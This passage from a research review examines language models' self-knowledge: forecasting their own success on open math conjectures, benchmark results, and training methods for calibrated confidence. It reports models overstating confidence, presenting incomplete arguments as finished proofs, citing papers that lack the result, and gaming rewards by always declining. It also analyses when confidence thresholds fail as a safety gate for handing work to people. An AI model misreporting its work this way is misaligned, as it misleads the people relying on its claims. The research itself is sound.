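The probabilities did better as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). The result was similar with a cutoff of 70%, where it solved 6 of the 26 conjectures at or above the cutoff and 3 of the 61 below it. A mathematician with time for only 17 conjectures would have got four solutions by taking the 17 rated highest, compared with about two by choosing at random.

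With only nine successes, the ranking could still be luck. If the probabilities had been uninformative, at least four of the nine solved conjectures would have fallen in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The nine are also not independent, since one argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues resampled related conjectures as groups, using a slightly larger set of 92, and got a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5.

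Unequal effort could also explain some of the match between the ratings and the results. The study did not fix the number of attempts or the amount of computation for each conjecture. If the system worked longer on conjectures it had rated highly, it would tend to solve more of them even if the ratings were unrelated to difficulty. For the same reason, the study can't show that following the ranking would have saved computation.

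The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, but part of the gap probably comes from letting the model choose the problems. Suppose a model considers 1,000 conjectures and has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 of them and a 5% chance of solving each of the other 950. It classifies 90% of each group correctly and puts the rest in the wrong group. Its list of 60% prospects will then contain 45 good ones and 95 poor ones, and it will solve about 32 of the 140, or 23%. The rate is this low because poor prospects are so common that, even with 90% of them classified correctly, they make up most of the list.

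A mathematician who asks a model for promising problems faces this situation, so the overconfidence matters in practice. The overconfidence might be smaller on problems that a person has chosen. The study kept only conjectures the model rated at 50% or higher, so it can't show how accurate lower ratings are. The model might correctly give most hopeless conjectures 5%. Another model, or the same model in another field, might also do better or worse.

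### What the failures had in common

The model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from another, usually simpler, statement. This can be real progress, but most of the difficulty may lie in proving that other statement.

Only one of the 87 conjectures had a 90% rating. It concerned a minimal hypersurface, a higher-dimensional relative of a soap film, and the model reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Another conjecture, rated at 85%, depended on the signs of two quantities, which the model couldn't establish. In other cases, numerical evidence clearly favoured one answer, but the margin disappeared as a parameter approached an extreme value. Ambiguous statements and outdated literature also made some problems look closer to a solution than they were.

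The model was much better at judging its results after an attempt than at predicting them. It claimed only partial progress on 75 conjectures. Its forecasts had implied more than 50 solutions, but of the 92 conjectures still open when it made them, it claimed to have answered only 11. Nine of those answers were real solutions, and the other two were the ones that exploited faulty statements. This restraint was partly due to the reviewing copies, which could reject a false proof before it counted as a claim.

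### First Proof

The three 2026 rounds of First Proof, the test of research problems with unpublished solutions, offer some evidence on whether other systems will report that they have no solution.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how two versions of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, performed in the first round, in February. The researchers had designed Aletheia to withhold answers it could not support, because they believed many mathematicians would trade some problem-solving ability for greater reliability. Both versions gave no answer to the same four problems, either reporting that they had found no solution or running out of time. In one of those cases, there was no answer because a final check rejected a proof as wrong.

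Withholding answers did not remove all the errors. Each version answered six problems, and experts accepted four answers from one version and five from the other, though they disagreed about one of the five. The rejected answers included a proof with a critical flaw and another based on a misreading of the question.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct, including two on problems that Aletheia had left blank. It first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but later concluded that it was wrong. The company made these judgements with help from outside experts, so they provide little evidence of whether the model could identify its own correct proofs, but they show how hard such proofs are to assess. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians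 struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Litt estimates that the models in this round together solved perhaps eight problems, but also produced thousands of pages of worthless text.

The second round, in June, had formal rules and expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems on ten problems and received 39 solutions. A technical fault caused the one missing solution, so no system declined a problem. All four submitted solutions to a geometry problem on which none had made substantial progress. However, the rules called for ten solutions from each system and did not penalize wrong ones.

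Referees in that round often found that the AI solutions covered routine steps in great detail but the hardest ones only briefly. Some justified a key step with "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. The weakness resembles the one in the geometric analysis study, but here the systems presented the incomplete arguments as finished proofs.

For the third round, in October, the organizers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank instead of submitting a wrong answer. A wrong solution could lose points, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness (*From Solvers to Research*).

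The chart of results in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that only one of the five systems left any problems unsubmitted: Siege, an Anthropic system that runs on Claude Opus 5.5. First Proof (2026) reports in its announcement that ProofCouncil, which combines GPT-6 Astra with other models, got nine of the ten problems right, two more than Astra did alone. Every submission from the system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors, so the penalty evidently didn't stop that system from submitting answers it should have withheld.

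Whether Siege was right to leave those problems blank depends on how it would have done on them. Other systems solved all of them, but Siege might still have failed.

### Why world events might be easier to predict

Models are now good at forecasting world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The two teams were statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026.

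A tie with professionals compares models with people, whereas the studies above compare models' forecasts with their actual success. No one has asked mathematicians to forecast their own success on the same 87 conjectures, and Khaitan and colleagues note that people often spend years on problems without getting anywhere. Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison for their coding tasks either, but they cite earlier research on trivia and drawings in which models judged their own answers about as well as people did, or better. Models and people might therefore be equally bad at predicting their own success. The Metaculus result also pools ten systems, which can cancel out individual errors, while the self-prediction studies used one model's forecast at a time.

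There is also reason to expect self-prediction to be harder, partly because a new model lacks a track record. A forecaster can often look up how frequently similar events have happened, but a new model's training text mostly describes the performance of older models. This can't fully explain overconfidence, because older models were generally weaker, so relying on their record should make a new model underconfident. Models in the contract experiment also remained overconfident after they were given a record of their own failures.

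Even a good record on open mathematical problems may not carry over to the next set. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, that its October release contained results on 372 of them (9%), and that 63% of those results were full solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%.

Another reason is that people can forecast an event, such as the fall of a government, without knowing how to bring it about. To estimate its chance of finding a proof, a model has to anticipate the step where it will get stuck, and it may be able to find that step only by attempting the proof. On short coding tasks, attempting the task predicts the result so well that Barkan and colleagues had to turn off reasoning. A partial attempt should also help on longer tasks, but it didn't reliably do so in their software repairs.

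The problem may also lie mostly in how a model judges the task, rather than in how it judges itself. That would be the case if it were just as overconfident about another model's chances, and there is some evidence for this. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT and Gemini overestimated both their own software patches and each other's. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen could predict Llama's success on questions about as well as Llama could.

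## Does training create the gap, and can training close it?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on a very large collection of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to requests, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Either pretraining or post-training could make a model worse at recognizing what it doesn't know.

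### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a base model would write false statements even if all of its training text were true. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, which is recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. A base model can take this test without further training if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. A model that does badly on the test must also write many false statements:

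$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the probability threshold and how often real text does.

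For birthdays, both corrections are small. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so errors far outnumber valid statements. Pretraining also tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

The last step concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help it work out another. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.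 The exact bound subtracts a term for sampling error, which is 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.

This result explains errors but not a lack of self-knowledge. A base model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 will almost always write the wrong birthday, yet its probabilities correctly reflect its complete uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an assistant, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which together revealed an uncertainty that no single answer expressed.

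### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

An assistant can avoid such errors by declining to answer, so hallucinations are not inevitable, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short summary of the paper. Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence largely on how people test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering and nothing by declining, so it should guess however small $p$ is.

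They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with zero for declining. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, one that is 80% likely gains 0.2, and one that is 75% likely breaks even. AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to $t = 0.5$.

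*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how ordinary scoring can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

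They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the effect when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right: before | Right: after | Wrong: before | Wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
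| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the safeguard removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. GPT-5 therefore had information about which answers to doubt but did not use it by default. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank the version with the safeguard lower.

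Stating the penalty in the prompt helped. When the penalty was one point, doing so raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident.

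Even if scoring rewards guessing, it may not be what causes models to guess. Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed far more readily than Gemini 4 Argon when they didn't know the answer. Right-or-wrong scoring also doesn't reward a model for claiming high confidence, since a model could guess, say it was only 20% sure, and get the same score. The incentive to guess therefore explains why models abstain too rarely better than it explains why they overstate their confidence.

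A penalty also can't teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that has the same confidence in every answer can respond to a higher penalty only by declining every question. The proposal also may not carry over to ordinary use because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, as the 2026 paper acknowledges.

### Calibration before and after post-training

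OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did.

More recent comparisons found similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instruction tuning raised the average accuracy of six open models by 3.7 percentage points but raised their expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns raised ECE by almost three more points. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on a broad multiple-choice exam after instruction tuning, regardless of the tuning dataset.

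The type of post-training may matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. A model trained to prefer some answers over others was significantly miscalibrated, while one trained only to imitate example answers did better. The proposed explanation is that imitation, like pretraining, rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, and preference training doesn't. This only partly agrees with the multiple-choice results, where imitation alone seems to harm calibration, but the two kinds of study measure different signals.

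Post-training may damage a base model's well-calibrated probabilities, but base models have little ability to state their confidence in words to begin with. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidence on questions that require combining several paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.53, and its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

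Most of these results also concern calibration, not discrimination. If post-training only pushes all of a model's probabilities towards 100%, a developer can correct them using a record of past answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' reports, and argue that training will keep harming calibration as long as developers don't measure it.

### Does training to reason help?

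Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of one for a right final answer and zero for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. Its accuracy on the training task rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.37, which is exactly the ECE of a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again the ECE of a model that always states 100% confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50 in both cases, which means that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

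The trained model still had some information about its mistakes. On the training task, the average probability of the tokens in its answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.72. The model could have used that information in its stated confidence, but the reward didn't encourage it to.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025. The models often gave more than 85% confidence to wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer, especially on questions they got wrong. The larger increase on wrong answers is hard to interpret, because longer reasoning changes which questions a model gets wrong, and even a calibrated model looks overconfident on its mistakes.

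Asking models to find flaws in their own reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model dated an art commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the right year was 1969. On review, it identified that the date rested on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

Other evidence on reasoning is also mixed. On LifeEval, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models did, but on AbstentionBench, reasoning training made models abstain less often. Reasoning itself may matter less than what developers reward during training.

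### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The most direct remedy is to train a model on examples of declining to answer. In a method called R-Tuning, researchers find out which questions a model can answer, then train it to answer those and to express uncertainty about the rest. For comparison in *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a version in which the model answered each question 256 times. If every attempt was wrong, they changed the target answer to "I don't know".

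Park and colleagues tested whether R-Tuning improves discrimination, again by comparing a model's trivia answers with its separate claims to know them. Their bias-corrected measure, type-2 $d'$, compares how often the model claims to know answers it gets right and answers it gets wrong:

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = z\bigl(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})\bigr) - z\bigl(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})\bigr)$$

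R-Tuning lowered a small Qwen model's score from 0.44 to −0.24, where 0 means that the claims carry no information. The model's accuracy fell from 43% to 21%. The share of its claims that matched its results rose from 60% to 78%, but a model with 21% accuracy could reach 79% by always saying that it didn't know.

This test may be unfair to R-Tuning, which doesn't train a model to answer separate questions about its knowledge. The same model's average precision, the measure used in the R-Tuning paper, rose from 15% to 93%. The model may have learned to recognize its limits in only one format, while losing half of its right answers.

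Results also depend on the model. Pan and colleagues found that R-Tuning worked well on a Qwen model but poorly on a Llama model. Another method, which trained the Llama model to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers, made it decline to answer too often. On one set of questions, accuracy with this method was 70%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

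Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

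$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of success, $q = p$, and by choosing the answer most likely to be right, since $p^2$ rises with $p$. Both parts of the reward are necessary, because with the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The table compares RLCR with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and with a third method, which adds a second model trained afterwards to predict which of the first model's answers are right. The last three columns are averages over six sets of questions not used in training.

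| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR did more than lower confidence everywhere, since a uniform drop would have left AUROC at 0.50. After RLCR, the model got about one fewer answer right per 100 on the training task and, on average, no fewer on other tasks. The AUROC of 0.68 on new tasks is more impressive than the result on the training task, which is partly due to that task's design. The researchers had removed relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of its questions, and a missing paragraph is a fairly obvious reason for doubt.

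Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and on unfamiliar tasks the model was sometimes highly confident in several answers that couldn't all be right. The new tasks range from school word problems to graduate-level science, so an average over them doesn't show whether the method works at the edge of the model's ability.

Training on mathematics gave weaker results, with an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects. Showing the model examples of good uncertainty analysis beforehand raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.66, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% under the ordinary reward.

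### Training a model to report what it knows

Park and colleagues developed a method called Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), which rewards a model for knowing whether it knows. It repeats four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add small random changes, $\epsilon_i$, to the weights of each copy.
2. Ask each copy a set of trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knows the answers.
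3. For each question, give 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", 1 point for a right answer with a "no", 1 point for a wrong answer with a "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes".
4. Move the original weights, $\theta$, towards the changes in high-scoring copies and away from those in low-scoring ones.

If $\hat{F}_i$ is a copy's score relative to the average, in standard deviations, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, the update is

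$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p$ on average by saying "yes" and 1 by saying "no", so it should claim to know an answer when $p$ is above 50%. The points for right answers keep the model from scoring well by always failing. When the researchers rewarded only the match between claims and results, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know", so it could easily predict its own failures.

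The table compares ESMA with calibration fine-tuning, which trains a model's confidence to match its accuracy. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Version | Type-2 $d'$ | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Original | 0.20 | 0.67 | 42.9% |
| 1.5B | Calibration fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.70 | 41.8% |
| 1.5B | ESMA | 0.93 | 0.75 | 41.9% |
| 3B | Original | 0.29 | 0.60 | 35.7% |
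| 3B | Calibration fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.64 | 37.0% |
| 3B | ESMA | 1.02 | 0.75 | 51.2% |
| 7B | Original | 0.64 | 0.68 | 50.4% |
| 7B | Calibration fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.71 | 51.8% |
| 7B | ESMA | 0.94 | 0.75 | 60.7% |

Calibration fine-tuning reduced the 3B model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 73% to 2%, but raised its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by only 0.04.

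ESMA improved discrimination in all three models without making them more cautious across the board. The 3B model claimed to know 18% of the answers before training and 51% afterwards. The increase in $d'$ overstates the gain, because much of the improvement came from making better use of information the model already had. The original 1.5B model's AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.6 under the usual bell-curve assumptions, three times the $d'$ of its yes-or-no claims. The evolutionary method may matter less than the reward, since standard reinforcement learning raised the 3B model's $d'$ to 0.87.

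The ability carried over to new facts. The researchers taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events and then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. Its $d'$ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, a gain the model couldn't have achieved by recognizing famous names.

On harder questions, the trained 3B model's ability to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't held up better than its sense of when to say "yes", and it claimed to know too much. On Natural Questions, it got 23% right, and its $d'$, which measures that ability, was 0.84, up from 0.34 before training. But its claims matched its results only 62% of the time, whereas always saying "no" would have matched 77% of the time. All of these tests used short factual questions, and Park and colleagues expect monitoring a long chain of reasoning to require a different skill.

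Models trained with ESMA also give fewer right answers when a user lets them say "I don't know". The 3B model's accuracy fell from 51% to 41%, and the 7B model's fell by about four percentage points.

### Labels that go out of date

R-Tuning's labels reflect what a model knew when the labels were made. If the model later learns to answer a question labelled "I don't know", training on that label teaches it to decline a question it can now answer. Outdated labels can also train the model to keep answering questions whose answers it has forgotten.

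In the ESMA experiment, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 51.2% during training. If someone had labelled the test questions using the original model's answers, at least 24% of the "I don't know" labels would have been wrong by the end. Some of the rise may come from better use of knowledge the model already had, since the original 3B model scored below the 1.5B one, but the labels would be wrong either way. ESMA avoids this problem by testing every copy of the model afresh.

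Labels can also be misleading from the start. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly has a 92% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts, so the rule that Pan and colleagues used for R-Tuning would usually label the question as one the model should answer. With 30 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer would be 26%.

Newer methods estimate difficulty from the answers a model gives during training. Pan and colleagues start with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. For each question, they sample several attempts from the current model and calculate $\hat{p}$, the share of right answers among those that didn't decline. They then add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the training signal for declining. If one of six answers is right, this raises the signal by 0.67, and if five are right, it lowers it by 0.67. The method did better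 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, but the gain was small and the results come from a single training run.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar adjustment with a Brier penalty for misplaced confidence. It reports a 30.8% reduction in average ECE across two models and three question sets. ECE alone doesn't show whether discrimination improved too.

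RLCR also scores each answer as the model gives it. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalize better partly because the model has to keep revising its confidence as it improves, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

Fresh estimates of a model's ability solve the problem only while training continues. Later training or access to a search engine can change what the model can do without updating what it has learned about its limits. Old estimates are most likely to be wrong for questions near the edge of the model's ability, because it will mostly still get the easiest questions right and the hardest ones wrong.

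## Can self-reported uncertainty serve as a safety signal?

The simplest way to use a model's confidence for safety is to let the model act alone when it is confident and hand the task to a person when it isn't. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) describes this rule for models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's request. The application accepts the model's choice if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the request on. Developers could use the same rule to decide which of an agent's code changes go live without review.

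This arrangement can fail on hard work even if the model's self-knowledge is as good there as on easy work.

### The same warning on routine and hard tasks

Suppose a model flags 80% of its errors as uncertain, along with 20% of its correct results. The table shows the results for 1,000 routine tasks, where the model gets 5% wrong, and 1,000 hard ones, where it gets 60% wrong. The last row assumes the model flags only half of its errors on the hard tasks.

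| | Errors | Results flagged | Results not flagged | Wrong but not flagged | Share of unflagged results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 50 | 230 | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Hard tasks, same signal | 600 | 560 | 440 | 120 | 27% |
| Hard tasks, weaker signal | 600 | 380 | 620 | 300 | 48% |

With the same signal, the share of unflagged results that are wrong rises from 1.3% to 27%, only because the model makes more mistakes. The signal lets through 20% of errors and 80% of correct results, so the absence of a flag divides the odds of an error by four:

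$$\text{odds of error without a flag} = \text{odds of error beforehand} \times \frac{1 - 0.8}{1 - 0.2}$$

When the model doesn't flag an answer, the odds that it is wrong fall from 1:19 to 1:76 (1.3%) on routine tasks and from 3:2 to 3:8 on hard tasks. More than one in four unflagged answers on hard tasks is still wrong. To reduce that to 1.3% with the same rate of false alarms, the model would have to flag 99.3% of its errors on those tasks.

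A flag is also a stronger sign of error on hard tasks, where 86% of flagged results are wrong, compared with 17% on routine tasks. A model's doubt is therefore a good reason to stop work on a hard task, though the absence of doubt is not enough reason to go ahead.

Even a perfect signal can't avoid handing over a large share of hard tasks. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the minimum. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate on all tasks and $\alpha$ the highest error rate a user will accept among the results the system releases. If it releases a share $p$ of its results, released errors can make up at most $\alpha p$ of the total and withheld errors at most $1-p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which gives

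$$\text{share handed over} = 1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

If a model gets 60% of its tasks wrong, a person has to take over at least 56% of them to bring the error rate on the rest down to 10%. The open models that Kotte tested on Natural Questions were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have to withhold at least 78% of their answers to reach the same target. Both minimums assume a signal that perfectly separates errors from correct results. Real signals rank some errors above correct results, so more tasks have to be handed over.

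### Choosing a threshold without knowing the answers

Researchers usually choose the threshold using tasks with known answers. They look for the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target, with a margin for chance variation. Work on this problem is called selective prediction, and its methods come with a statistical guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the new tasks resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) calls this assumption essential to its guarantee but too strong in practice.

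Thresholds carry over well when the assumption is true. *Knowing When to Quit* tuned thresholds on one half of a test set to reach a target abstention rate. On the other half, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

A modest change in difficulty can break the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tuned a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard school science questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. When hard questions rose from a third to half of the test, Qwen3-4B exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Part of the increase came from using the model's own confidence to define difficulty. When another model's confidence was used instead, Qwen3-4B exceeded the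 limit in 31% of trials.

Frontier work is more like their harshest test, in which they tuned the threshold only on easy questions and then applied it to hard ones. They again used another model to define difficulty, and Qwen was wrong on 23% of the answers it gave, more than twice the target. When the mix of difficulties changed, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions almost eliminated violations of the target for Qwen and a Llama model. But this requires hard questions with known answers and a way to tell how hard each new question is.

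A threshold can fail even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues kept the science questions but asked the model to write out its reasoning, 20% of the answers accepted under the old threshold were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

Larger changes do more damage. When Kotte tuned thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, such as trivia and then Natural Questions, the models missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 cases. The models were wrong at least 40% of the time on every new dataset, so no threshold could have met the target without many more handovers. *XDecideBench* (2026) found that a change of language can have a similar effect. Microsoft's Decision-1, the best of the tested models on an English reading test, was confidently wrong on a question from the Burmese version. *Uncertainty-Driven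 Reliability* (2025) reports that as images and synthetic data moved further from the training examples, abstention no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones, so the ranking of inputs had failed as well as the threshold.

Better methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar et al., 2026) tested small models under changes such as new topics and requests that no available option covered. Error rates exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a score that combined several signs of uncertainty, compared with 5 to 15 with the model's highest option probability alone. The paper notes that no guarantee is possible for a kind of change the system hasn't encountered.

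*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tuned thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and applied them to another, and the error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. Both collections contain the same kind of writing, so this is a smaller change than moving from solved problems to open ones.

The obvious remedy is to tune the threshold again on the new tasks, but this requires new answers. Suppose a user wants 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below $\varepsilon$. Even if every accepted answer in the sample turns out to be right, the sample size $n$ must satisfy

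$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05$$

For a 10% error rate, that means at least 29 accepted answers. This is easy to arrange for science questions but much harder for open problems, where checking one answer may take an expert weeks and most attempts fail. Khaitan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 conjectures and got only nine solutions.

Adjusting the threshold as results come in doesn't fully solve this either. Kotte tested a method that does so, and it missed the target just as often. The method got feedback only on answers it had released, and Kotte proves that with such feedback, no system that releases anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary change. A monitor that also got feedback on the withheld answers never exceeded the target. Someone who relies on a threshold should therefore check some of the model's answers on the tasks it hands over, as well as on those it keeps.

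### What each use requires

A reviewer who has time to check 100 of 1,000 results needs the model's confidence only to discriminate between right and wrong results. If the least confident results contain the most errors, the reviewer should start there, even if every stated confidence is far too high. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) supports this use. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were poorly calibrated, but on many tasks they separated its right predictions from its wrong ones, with AUROCs as high as about 0.9. On other tasks AUROCs were as low as 0.4, and they tended to be highest on tasks the model was already good at. Ranking results for review is the least demanding use of self-reported confidence, but it too may work worst on the tasks that most need review.

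If a model acts alone whenever its confidence passes a threshold, that confidence must be calibrated on the tasks at hand, because the user has to know what error rate a given level of confidence implies. The confidence must also distinguish somewhat between correct and incorrect answers, or the system will accept everything or nothing.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, evaluate confidence by the decisions it would lead to. A user with threshold $t$ accepts any answer with a stated confidence $s$ of at least $t$. The score for each decision follows the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Since different users have different thresholds, the measure averages over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. An answer then contributes

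$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if it is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

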